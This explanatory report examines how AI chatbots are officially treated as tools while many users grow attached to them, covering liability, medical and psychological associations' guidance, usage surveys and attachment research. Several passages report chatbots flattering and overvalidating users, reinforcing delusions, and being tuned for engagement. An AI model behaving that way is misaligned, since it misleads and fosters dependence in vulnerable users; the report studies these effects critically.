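# AI classified as a tool, users attached to it: the gaps in liability, consent and safety

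## What it means to call AI a tool, and what it means to be attached to it

Chatbots are computer programs that answer people in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to produce a plausible reply. Regulators, professional bodies and many developers use the tool framing, in which a chatbot is an instrument with a stated purpose and people or companies are responsible for its use. But many users talk to the same programs as they would to a friend, a partner or a therapist, and some grieve when a program disappears.

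Mike (not his real name) created a character named Anne on an app called Soulmate. When the app closed in 2023, he said he felt he was losing the love of his life. Jaime Banks, who studies human communication at Syracuse University, heard from dozens of Soulmate users around the time of the shutdown, many of them in deep grief, as David Adam reports in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. Legally, a company had stopped supplying a piece of consumer software, and any obligations it had to Mike were to him as a customer.

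Mike's account of Anne and the law's account of Mike can both be true, because the phrase "just a tool" combines several different claims. The people Banks talked to understood that the chatbot was not a real person, and they said their feelings about the connection were real anyway.

### What "just a tool" can mean

Someone who calls a chatbot a tool may mean that it has no mind and so feels and intends nothing, that people and companies are responsible for what it does, or that its users pick it up for a task and put it down afterwards. The first is a claim about what the system is, the second is a rule that people adopt, and the third is a prediction about users that can turn out false.

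In 2010, British academics and industry people drafted a set of rules for robotics at a retreat organised by two UK research councils. Their *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) calls robots "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools". The group uses the word "tools" mostly to discuss responsibility. If a robot breaks the law, one or more human beings must answer for it, and the group suggested a register, like the one for cars, so that an injured person would know where to start. They also assume that robots have no inner life, since they write of an "illusion of emotions and intent".

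The group's fourth principle assumes that owners will become attached to robots rather than treat them as instruments. The group writes that a robot toy may give comfort and even a form of companionship to people who cannot keep a pet, but that once an owner is attached, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs and charge the family for them. To prevent this, the group proposed that anyone who deals with a robot should be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is. It found this rule the hardest of the five to put into words.

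Bryson (2016), one of the drafters, writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the academics at the meeting were strikingly unanimous that the greatest moral hazard lay in robots' charisma and in people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines. Companies and governments could use the resulting confusion to present a robot as the responsible party. For this group at least, insisting on the word "tool" was partly a response to attachment, because they expected people to lose sight of the fact that robots are tools.

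The claim about responsibility doesn't depend on the claim about minds. A dog presumably has a mind of some kind, and its keeper can still be liable for the damage it does. Likewise, proof that chatbots have feelings would not release their makers from liability. Neither claim determines how users behave. Mike could love Anne even if she were mindless software and a company were fully responsible for her, so his attachment is not evidence against classifying her as a tool.

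The difficulty arises when regulators predict users' behaviour from the product's label. Banks's interviewees already knew they were talking to an AI, so they are a counterexample to any disclosure rule that assumes informed users will keep their distance. The same difficulty arises when a regulator looks at the maker's stated purpose, as medical device rules do, and infers the risk from it. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) observe that companies often market companion AI as entertainment or wellness, while users may disclose sensitive matters to it and use it in place of professional support.

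What users call the system is not a reliable guide either. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that "just a tool" dominated the written answers when researchers asked Americans who use AI for social or personal purposes to describe their relationship with it. One respondent described AI as simply a place to vent suicidal feelings without fear of judgment, and added that they felt no relationship with it. This person saw AI as a tool, but using it this way carries risks that using a calculator does not. A system may also not feel like a tool to someone who calls it one. Leonardo Borges, an engineer, built an assistant called Liv on Anthropic's Claude model, gave it an avatar and a phone number, and let it into his group chats. Although he had built Liv himself, *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) includes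 the line "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one."

How a person perceives an AI system seems to affect how they relate to it. Rose Guingrich, a psychology researcher at Princeton, has been asking people who had never used a companion app to try one for three weeks. Scientific American reports that in early results, participants who saw the app as a tool asked it questions as they would a search engine, while those who saw it as an extension of their own mind used it like a journal. Only participants who perceived it as a separate agent seemed to form something like a friendship with it. The trial is unfinished and involves dozens of people, but if the results hold up, some customers will treat a product as a tool while others treat the same product as a friend, and a rule based only on the product will miss that difference.

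### An old reaction

Attachment to conversational programs predates large language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that searched a typed sentence for keywords and turned the sentence into a question or a prompt. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began a conversation with it and soon wanted him to leave the room.

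Thirty years later Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford, argued that such behaviour is ordinary. In their experiments people were polite to computers and assigned gender to synthetic voices. When a computer asked people to rate its own performance, they gave kinder ratings than when they answered the same questions elsewhere. Nass and his co-workers named the finding "computers are social actors". They attributed it to mindlessness, meaning that cues trigger social habits automatically. People need not anthropomorphise the machine in the deliberate sense of believing that it has human traits such as feelings or intentions.

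When Heyselaar repeated one of the original experiments in 2023, participants did not apply social norms to an ordinary desktop computer. Borges and Gill take this as support for their view that the threshold for social responses has risen, so that a bare text box no longer triggers social habits but a name, a persistent memory and a place in the user's contact list still do. They may be right, but this reading of a failed replication suits their argument, and their own evidence consists of one engineer's experience and twelve interviews. A safer conclusion is that people do not respond socially to just any computer, and that the features of the particular system matter. Which features matter, and how a bond grows from them, is a question for studies of attachment itself.

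### Attachment, parasocial bonds and dependence

The literature often conflates different terms for what users feel. In this report, *relational attachment* means a lasting emotional bond in which a user seeks the system out for comfort or company and is distressed by its loss. Mike's grief fits this definition. *Emotional dependence* is reliance on a system for emotional support that the user finds hard to limit, or that displaces other support or ordinary functioning.

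A person can be attached to a chatbot without depending on it, or depend on it without being attached. Someone may chat with a companion every evening and mourn it if it vanished, yet still keep up friendships and a job. The respondent who vents suicidal feelings to a chatbot but feels no relationship with it might be dependent without being attached, depending on what else that person has. Attachment is not in itself a harm, so a rule against dependence need not prohibit it.

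Users give some of the plainest descriptions of dependence when a service fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute monitored a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, an app for conversation with AI characters. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* recounts that posting rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate during one outage. Large numbers of posters described anxiety and restlessness, or said they were losing sleep or neglecting responsibilities. These self-descriptions come from people who chose to post on a fan forum during an outage, so they show that such reactions occur but are weak evidence of how common they are.

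*Parasocial relationship* is the oldest of the terms. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl wrote in 1956 about the bonds that audiences form with radio and television performers. The AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a news anchor, misses the anchor when the anchor is on vacation and may grieve when the anchor retires. Schramm's *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* explains that such a bond is one-sided because the performer's actions reach the viewer but the viewer's reactions cannot reach the performer.

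A chatbot answers the individual user, adapts to what the user has said, and may bring it up again next week. Writing about romantic chatbots in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, Grohol (2026) argues that this responsiveness may feel closer to mutual intimacy than any earlier medium did. But replies do not make the relationship mutual. In a 2025 review that Borges and Gill discuss, Liu warns that the interactivity of chatbots tempts researchers to overstate how reciprocal the exchange is. Borges and Gill keep the word "parasocial" because the user still grants social standing to something that cannot return it.

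The word "parasocial" therefore only partly fits chatbots. A news anchor is a person who could care about the viewer but has never heard of them, whereas a chatbot takes in what the user tells it and replies but, on the usual view, is not someone who could care. The term leaves out this exchange, in which a chatbot can give bad advice or ask the user to stay a little longer.

### Companion apps, health chatbots and general assistants

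Makers sell these products for different purposes. A *companion app* offers continuing social or romantic conversation with an AI character. In Replika, for example, users shape the character's appearance and backstory, and must pay to set its status to partner or spouse. Another companion app, XiaoIce, began at Microsoft and had communicated with more than 660 million users by its developers' count. A *health chatbot*, such as Woebot, which draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, offers support for health or mental health, whether or not it is a regulated medical device. Grohol notes that makers of purpose-built therapeutic chatbots generally define their scope, document safety protocols and involve clinicians in the design. A *general assistant*, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a multipurpose chatbot that its maker does not sell mainly for companionship or care. It has no treatment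 protocol and follows the user's lead in conversation.

Li and colleagues rightly sort the research in much the same way, since the best evidence of benefit comes from trials of therapeutic chatbots, and it would be a mistake to credit a companion app with those results.

These categories describe products, but people also use general assistants for personal conversations. Among the Americans in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey who use AI for social or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 64% had used Gemini, compared with 8% for Character.AI. The question covered use for any purpose, so the figures don't show which products people used for personal conversations. But so few of them used a companion app that most of these conversations almost certainly took place on general assistants, which a law covering only companion apps would miss.

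### How many people

Estimates run from 4% to about three quarters, depending on whom the researchers ask and what they count.

The largest recent study, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Among those with an AI companion, nearly half of Australians rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of Poles did, and the most common rating in most countries was middling. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers say they cannot tell which leads to the other.

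Nearly half of 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25 had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to a survey reported in Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026). In the same survey, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, while 37% found it easy with a psychologist. American figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. The survey in The Star's *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (2025) counted any use of chatbots designed for personal conversation. CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help* reports on another survey, which asked teenagers what they used chatbots for and found that 12% had used them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

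The figures for adults vary nearly as widely. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten had turned to them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. In Britain, the AI Security Institute asked 2,028 people about companionship, emotional support and social interaction together, and found that 33% had used AI for these purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily.

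The Elon researchers classified 27% of American adult internet users as AI companion users. Their definition is broad, since using a chatbot for fun was enough to qualify. Of the people in this group, 20% had used AI when feeling lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%.

None of these surveys measures attachment as defined above. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) came closest when it asked its sample of 1,000 companion users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. 36% said they would not miss it at all, 40% would miss it a bit, and 24% would miss it a lot. That last group comes to between 6% and 7% of American adults who use the internet.

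## Why professional bodies and developers call AI a tool

Doctors' and psychologists' associations wrote most of their policies on AI with software for clinicians in mind. A doctor might use such software to read a heart ultrasound or draft notes, and then decide what to do. Calling the software a "tool" keeps the decision, and the blame for a bad one, with the doctor. The associations have had to stretch the word to include chatbots that people confide in with no doctor involved.

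### Tools in a clinician's hands

The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, uses the abbreviation AI for "augmented intelligence". Its House of Delegates chose the term to stress that software should assist human intelligence rather than replace it, according to the association's *Augmented intelligence in medicine*. The American Psychiatric Association also uses the term in *The Basics of Augmented Intelligence*.

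In June 2026, American Medical Association delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* applies this principle to health insurers as well as doctors, and opposes software that replaces a physician's review when an insurer decides what to cover. Calling AI a tool therefore also protects doctors' authority against other institutions. Patients may well want that protection, but the association has its own interest in the wording.

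The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, acknowledges in its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) that the word "augmented" helps the profession lobby policymakers. Under the principle "AI is a Tool", it explains that AI should serve healthcare goals and not become an end in itself. It concedes that the comparison with older instruments is imperfect, because AI systems may appear to learn and adapt without continuous human input. To address this, it calls for a "physician in the loop", which means that a licensed physician, not just any user, must review the software's output before it affects a patient's care.

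The World Medical Association says that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician. It also says that developers, physicians and healthcare organisations should share legal liability according to their roles. These positions are hard to reconcile. The first may be a professional duty and the second a rule about who pays, but a doctor misled by a hidden flaw in the software would still want to know the boundary between them.

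Psychologists' organisations assign the duty in much the same way. The American Psychological Association issued guidance for practitioners in June 2025. Its introduction, quoted by kipcurrierethics (2025) in *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology*, describes "AI-driven tools" for clinical decisions, documentation and engaging patients. According to *Navigating the APA's AI Ethical Guidance* (2025), a summary by Videra Health, which sells such products, psychologists should be open with clients about AI, check that the tools work and keep a human in charge. The Australian Psychological Society holds psychologists fully responsible for anything AI produces in their practice. Its article on the guidelines includes a warning about AI scribes, programs that write up sessions, because some now suggest next steps for the client and a tired clinician may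 simply accept them.

Calling AI a tool does not settle whether its maker or its user is responsible for it. According to *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, from the association of North American psychology licensing boards (ASPPB), some jurisdictions make mental health professionals ultimately responsible for their use of AI and hold the platforms harmless. A trained and licensed psychologist should arguably carry that responsibility, but it would be much harder to defend placing it on a lonely sixteen-year-old who is also a user.

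The World Medical Association's statement is worded mainly for clinicians and has no provision for patients who become attached to software. The British group that drafted the robotics principles in 2010 expected attachment and used the word "tool" partly to stop manufacturers from exploiting it, so its wording is aimed at manufacturers and the public.

### Patients with no clinician in the loop

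In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued guidance for the public, the *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*. It covers consumer products that people use for mental health, whatever their makers intended, but not regulated digital treatments or software for clinicians. The association advises people not to use chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional, though they may be a useful addition to ongoing treatment.

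One of the American Psychological Association's concerns is that chatbots can create a false sense of therapeutic alliance, the trusting working relationship between patient and therapist that is among the best predictors of successful treatment. A therapist supports a patient and also challenges them when that would help. The association warns that many chatbots tend to agree with the user, and that the relationship is one-sided even if it doesn't feel that way.

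In this advisory, the association uses "tool" as advice about how to behave, and wants clinicians to encourage patients to treat AI apps as tools for practice. A person with social anxiety, for example, might practice introducing themselves with a chatbot, but must eventually try it with people. This is sensible advice for someone with a therapist to remind them, but the association notes that many people turn to chatbots because they can't find or afford a therapist.

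The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes a survey of more than 1,200 licensed psychologists, more than three-quarters of whom said that patients discuss AI in therapy. Some of those patients want extra support or a diagnosis, and others use AI for friendship and intimate relationships. Because the figure is a share of psychologists, it doesn't show what share of patients do any of this.

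The American Medical Association raised similar concerns in April 2026, when it wrote to three congressional caucuses. In *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*, its chief executive, John Whyte, names emotional dependency among the serious risks against which these products lack consistent safeguards. The announcement calls them "augmented intelligence (AI) chatbots", although there is no clinician's judgment to augment when a person talks to a chatbot at home. The association seems aware that its older categories don't fit. According to Healthcare Dive, it argued that current frameworks did not anticipate software that can move from casual conversation to therapeutic guidance within a single exchange.

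Both associations want lawmakers to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The American Psychological Association adds that "therapist" is an unregulated term in most US states, so a bot that uses the word may be claiming less than its users think. Denying the software professional standing in this way is useful, but it is separate from managing attachment, because a user can know that a chatbot has no licence and still miss it when it is gone.

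The psychologists' association also wants standards for each kind of product that people use for mental health, whether or not the maker intended that use. It still calls AI a tool, but it no longer accepts that how closely anyone examines a product should depend on the maker's description.

### How companies describe the same products

Companies have reasons to describe a product differently to regulators and customers. According to the American Psychological Association, they market general chatbots for finding information, getting work done and generating ideas. They build wellness apps to help with problems such as stress but make no medical claims, so regulators do not treat the apps as medical devices. The association also warns of products that claim, without clinical validation, to offer therapy, hold a licence or have training in particular therapeutic methods.

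Companies that make companion apps such as Replika are selling a relationship. A company that has sold someone a virtual spouse has little basis for treating the customer's attachment as a misunderstanding of the software.

The mismatch is less obvious in general assistants, which can encourage attachment through their manner even when their marketing doesn't mention it. The American Psychological Association points to warm personalised replies, avatars and flattery, and argues that companies often engineer the underlying models to hold users' attention, much as social media companies do with endless scrolling. It asks developers to state clearly and persistently that the user is talking to an AI which cannot replace professional care. It also asks them to prompt users to take breaks, limit the system's memory so that it doesn't create the illusion of a continuous relationship, and make the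 system less human-like. These design changes probably matter more than the notice, because a notice alone leaves users to resist the attachment that the rest of the product encourages.

Some companies' policies fit poorly with the word "tool" for another reason. In *Just-A-Toolians*, the pseudonymous essayist theposthumanist complains that companies admit in their own documents that they are uncertain about their systems' moral status, yet scold users, through their guardrails, for exploring the same idea. The complaint about tone may be fair, but a company that doesn't know whether its system has moral standing can, without contradicting itself, discourage users from assuming that it does.

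### The case for the label

Joanna Bryson argued for the tool framing in a 2010 essay with the deliberately harsh title *Robots Should Be Slaves*. People own robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, she argued, so they must answer for what robots do. In her view, describing robots as persons dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about where responsibility and resources should go.

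When a companion chatbot gives a cruel or dangerous reply, people may blame the character instead of the company that wrote its instructions. People decide what to build, and Bryson thinks they should avoid building machines to which they would have obligations.

Her argument concerns power and blame, while Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) make a clinical argument about what users come to believe. In *Tool or Companion?*, they argue that people should treat conversational AI primarily as a tool that supports human care and relationships. They draw on earlier research in psychiatry, psychology and computing and present no new data.

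They trace part of the problem to training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers adjust it using people's ratings of its replies. Raters tend to reward replies that seem helpful and warm, and users do something similar when they pick the answer they like best. This pushes a model towards what Maurich Novelli and colleagues call overvalidation, in which it affirms whatever the user says or feels without correcting it. It also encourages sycophancy, which is agreement at the expense of accuracy. Users who feel validated trust the system more and return to it, and they carry the thoughts it has affirmed into the rest of their lives.

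The paper discusses a study of real chat logs from people who experienced delusional thinking while using chatbots. Users influenced the chatbots' replies strongly but briefly, while the chatbots' influence on users lasted longer. Over long conversations, delusions persisted mainly because the chatbot stayed consistent with its own earlier statements. This is disturbing, but we can't tell from the logs of people who became delusional how often ordinary conversations go this way.

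Maurich Novelli and colleagues also raise a concern about empathy. People often rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones, although the ratings may fall once people learn the source. The paper describes an experiment by Wenger and colleagues in which participants tended to rate the AI replies higher but generally preferred to receive empathy from a person. One explanation is that people want more from empathy than good wording. A chatbot takes no risk when a user confides in it and can't be held accountable for its replies. A therapist is accountable, sets goals with the patient, and judges when comfort would be the wrong response.

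The most speculative part of the paper concerns stress. According to one theory, the brain treats the company of other people as normal and relies on it to manage threat and effort. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis for future research, that someone who gets used to a partner that is always available and never threatening may find human company harder work afterwards.

Maurich Novelli and colleagues still think that chatbots with clear limits can help people keep a journal, track symptoms or learn about a condition. They cite a national randomised trial in which a chatbot fine-tuned by experts reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders.

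The paper gives good reasons not to mistake a chatbot for someone who cares, but much weaker reasons to think that calling it a "tool" will prevent the mistake. The paper itself says a harmful loop can begin with purely functional use, such as a request for technical help, when the user presumably did see the chatbot as a tool. It also cites a four-week trial in which participants who reported more trust in a chatbot and more social attraction to it showed greater emotional dependence. But the dependence may have led to the trust, or something else, such as loneliness, may have caused both.

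Maurich Novelli and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that whether a system acts as a tool or a companion depends on design, interaction and the user's perception, and is not inherent in the technology. On that view, developers and clinicians have to make a system function as a tool, which is harder than calling it one. They also call for designs that limit one-sided bonds, clinicians who know what to look for and policy to back them, and making the system a tool would depend mostly on these measures.

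### The case against the label

The essay *Just-A-Toolians* argues that calling AI a tool causes the harm the label's supporters want to prevent. People don't keep up their social defences around a hammer. If companies and experts tell them that a chatbot is a tool too, they start using it without the caution they would bring to a conversation with a stranger. When it jokes with them and seems to understand them, they are unprepared for what they feel.

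theposthumanist bases an argument about informed consent on this. Users were told they were dealing with a fancy form of autocomplete. Nobody warned them that long conversations might produce a bond, or that a company could end it at any moment, and they were already attached by the time they found out. The argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on the essay's further claim that chatbots are nonhuman minds. Medicine labels, for example, warn about dependence even though medicines have no minds.

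A related complaint is that the label shames people. Those who admit to a bond with a chatbot are told they are deluded, so they stop talking about it, perhaps even to people who could help. The essayist wrote anonymously until recently for fear of stigma. This testimony doesn't show how many users fail to report harm out of shame, but clinicians should take the possibility seriously. The American Psychological Association lists concealing chatbot use as a sign of over-reliance, but a user who expects ridicule also has a reason to conceal it.

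The essay argues that calling AI a tool protects companies because it lets them treat customers' attachment as confusion. If a company accepted that the attachment was real, withdrawing a model could count as harming its customers, and they might expect a say in the decision.

Bryson fears the opposite, that companies will escape responsibility by encouraging people to see machines as more than tools. A company could advertise its AI as more than a tool, then call it just a tool when someone complains. But the protection that *Just-A-Toolians* describes comes from the word "just". A ladder is a tool, and its maker is still responsible for a faulty rung. "Tool" becomes an excuse when a company uses it to mean that users' feelings are not its concern, and that position is hard to maintain about a risk that the main American associations of doctors and psychologists have publicly described.

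The essay by theposthumanist also wrongly claims that every research paper points away from the tool category. Maurich Novelli and colleagues review much of the same research on attachment and conclude that the category needs reinforcing.

Relational accounts offer a more systematic objection. They start from how people and other beings live with one another, whereas most theories of moral standing start from a being's inner traits, such as whether it can suffer. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, apply this approach to chatbots. They argue that nobody can currently verify whether an artificial system has experiences, so rules that depend on an answer will not account for the bonds people are already forming. They compare seven AI governance frameworks and find that all treat every encounter between a person and an AI system as tool use.

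Their alternative includes a relational impact assessment, which would examine the bonds a system produces, and graduated levels of moral consideration, though they do not claim that current systems are conscious. Their claim that no regulatory instrument distinguishes sustained emotional bonds from ordinary tool use is too sweeping now that some laws deal specifically with companion chatbots.

A regulator could require an impact assessment of a companion app and still regard the app as a tool, since the assessment would protect the user. The proposal for graduated moral consideration goes further and raises Bryson's worry. Pasandi and Pasandi support it with an experiment with 1,163 participants, in which emotional expression was one of four features that made people more inclined to grant an AI system moral consideration. The finding also means that a company could raise its product's apparent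 moral standing by making it more expressive, which is the sort of design that critics of companion apps want to restrain.

### Asking patients about the bond

Clinicians can ask patients what a chatbot means to them without settling any of this first. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) propose interview questions for doing so in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*. AWARE stands for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning.

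In the interview, the clinician first asks which AI tools the patient uses, how often, and what personal or medical information they share, then asks why they use them. An hour a day of help with coursework means something different from an hour a day of reassurance, and Hudon and colleagues think a clinician can often learn more from the motive than from the amount of use.

The suggested questions about attachment include how the patient would describe their relationship with AI and what it is like when they can't use it. A clinician might also ask how the patient decides when to trust AI and when to trust other people. Hudon and colleagues keep attachment separate from the later topics because a bond may matter clinically even if the patient is in touch with reality, nobody is in danger, and the patient is managing daily life well. They warn clinicians not to assume that a patient who prefers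 AI is ill or will become steadily more dependent.

In the questions on reality and risk, the clinician asks whether conversations with AI have affected the patient's beliefs or treatment decisions, and whether the patient has discussed suicide or self-harm with it. A worrying answer calls for a standard psychiatric assessment, which the framework does not replace. The last group of questions covers AI's effects, good or bad, on the patient's sleep, work, relationships and treatment.

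Hudon and colleagues give an example of a note a clinician might write about an imagined patient who spends one to two hours a day with ChatGPT for emotional support and problem solving. The patient feels understood by it, doesn't describe preferring it to people, and reports coping better with anxiety. A note that just read "uses ChatGPT" or recorded an unhealthy attachment would have missed these details.

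Hudon and colleagues thus keep the word "tools" in the framework's opening question and still take the bond seriously. The neutral question addresses part of the complaint about shame, because patients may be more willing to answer it honestly, but whether they are is unknown. Hudon and colleagues built the framework from their reading of the literature, without formally consulting patients or other clinicians, and nobody has validated it. They offer it for teaching and as a flexible interview guide, not as a screening test.

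It also needs a clinician to ask the questions, and many people who rely on chatbots do not have one. The answers go into one patient's notes, which the chatbot's maker will never see. The American Medical Association has asked Congress to require continuing safety monitoring of mental health chatbots and reports of adverse events. Such a reporting system could pass what clinicians learn to makers and regulators, if it counted dependence and grief as reportable events.

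## How people become attached to software they know is software

Attachment to a chatbot usually grows over weeks of ordinary use. In interviews and forum posts, people describe starting with a task or out of curiosity, getting a reply that makes them feel understood, and then telling the chatbot something personal. Later the chatbot brings up what they told it, they start talking to it every day, and eventually they call it a friend, a partner or a therapist. Not everyone follows this pattern. Some people never confide in a chatbot, and others install a companion app because they want a partner right away.

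The sequence resembles how psychologists describe relationships between people. According to social penetration theory, relationships deepen as two people gradually disclose more to each other. Attachment theory, first developed to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers, holds that people try to stay near an attachment figure, turn to that person for comfort, and explore more confidently because the person is there. Researchers use both theories to explain attachment to chatbots, but it is hard to tell from interviews what caused a user's feelings. Only a few experiments have changed one feature of a chatbot and measured the result. Their findings support some of the users' own explanations, but mostly not those about memory.

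### Starting with a task

People often start using a general assistant without looking for companionship. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 people who had used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week for at least a month, half on each, and interviewed 15 from each group. Of the 15 ChatGPT users interviewed, 13 mainly wanted help with work or other tasks, but about a third had also come to confide in it. One man first asked it for medical information after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later turned to it for emotional support as well. Nearly all the Replika users wanted companionship, but about half also used their companion for practical things such as help with writing or a foreign language.

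Constant availability is probably the product feature that matters most at this stage. A ChatGPT user told Manoli and colleagues that no human would put up with him asking "why?" for twelve hours a day. A Replika user whose disability keeps her mostly at home valued a companion that was unlikely to leave her. These explanations are plausible, but they come only from the users themselves, and none of the trials described below compared a chatbot that is always available with one available only at set hours.

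*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional reliance on AI commonly starts in routine work, much as colleagues become friends. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the recipient, and gets a sympathetic answer. The experience is better than expected, so next time they are more likely to turn to the AI and less likely to turn to a person. The paper calls this path dependence.

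An analysis of a Reddit community about AI companions found that many members had not been looking for one. But the many people who only wanted help with a task, such as writing an email, and never became attached don't post there, so the forum can't show how often this kind of use leads to attachment.

A 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI has been cited as evidence of path dependence. In the trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and asked before and after whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the personal group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the open-ended group, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%, and in the non-personal group, preferences hardly changed.

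The open-ended group is the fairest test of the argument, because the researchers had told the personal group what to talk about. In the non-personal group, a month of conversation did not make people want to confide in an AI, which suggests that the bond depends on the conversation turning personal, not just on frequent use. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people's stated preferences may not match what they later do.

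### Stated motives and actual chats

People's stated reasons for using a chatbot can understate how personal their conversations are. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Asked for their main reason for using it, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. A smaller group of 237 donated their chat histories, a total of 4,664 sessions. Zhang and colleagues used language models to classify these and found that 92.9% of the donors had at least one companionship-like conversation.

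*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) compares the 11.8% with the 92.9% and concludes that students underestimate their emotional engagement with AI. Both numbers appear in the original study, but it sampled adult Character.AI users, not students. The comparison is also weak. The 11.8% is a share of all survey respondents and refers to their main reason for using the app, while the 92.9% is a share of the fifth who donated chats, and a single conversation was enough to count. Someone who uses the app mainly for entertainment but once acted out a romance would count toward the second figure without being wrong about their main reason.

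Zhang and colleagues report that 92.9% of all donors had at least one companionship-like chat, and that 47.8% of people who did not name companionship as their main use did. Both figures can be right only if about 86% of donors named companionship as their main use, compared with 11.8% of the full sample, so one of the percentages probably has a different base from the one stated. The free-text answers are safer evidence. Of the people who gave a main reason other than companionship, 46.8% still described the relationship in companionship terms.

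### A reply that seems to come from someone

The strongest evidence that a chatbot's manner causes attachment comes from a British experiment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a direction in an open language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. By adding or subtracting this "steering vector", they could adjust how strongly the model showed that behaviour. At high settings it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At low settings it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to different versions, and each person talked to theirs for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

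Participants rated their reactions on 100-point scales. Compared with versions of the same model that talked more coldly, the relationship-seeking ones raised sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points and the sense of being understood by about 10. They also moved people's view of the AI about 14 points from "tool" towards "friend", though on average people still put it closer to a tool. This shift was present after the first week and then held steady. Users did not find the warmer versions more helpful.

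The effects of warmth on attachment peaked at a moderate setting of 0.5, and the strongest setting, 1.0, put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found them becoming steadily more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of 0.28, so ordinary assistants could become warmer before users would start to object.

The experiment can't show whether jokes, feigned emotion or personal interest matters most, because the steering vector changed all three together. Before language models, Bickmore and Picard found in a month-long study, cited in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), that a program's deliberate relationship-building affected how much people liked and trusted it and whether they wanted to keep using it.

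Persistent questions from a chatbot may contribute to attachment. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion called Day. When Day kept returning to one subject and asking how it had made them feel, participants were more inclined to see intentions behind the questions, and some felt pushed. One said, "It has a mind of its own." Yun and colleagues then showed participants Day's hidden instructions, which left some feeling more in control and others disenchanted. Because the study had only 22 participants and no comparison group, further experiments are needed to measure any possible effect.

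The evidence on whether a voice strengthens attachment is mixed. The 28-day trial with OpenAI also assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists the format among the factors that influenced emotional dependence. The researchers reported that voice at first seemed to produce less dependence than text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users.

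Critics often blame attachment on the software's agreement with users. The evidence is indirect and shows mainly that people like being agreed with. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions. Flattering validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs. Users gave the conversations studied a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general. But people can enjoy flattery without becoming attached to the software that flatters them, and Kirk and colleagues did not vary agreement separately from warmth.

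### Confiding in it

In the British experiment, people were willing to confide even in a cold, formal chatbot. Comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, far above the other measures of attachment, and the warmer versions raised it by only about 2.5 points.

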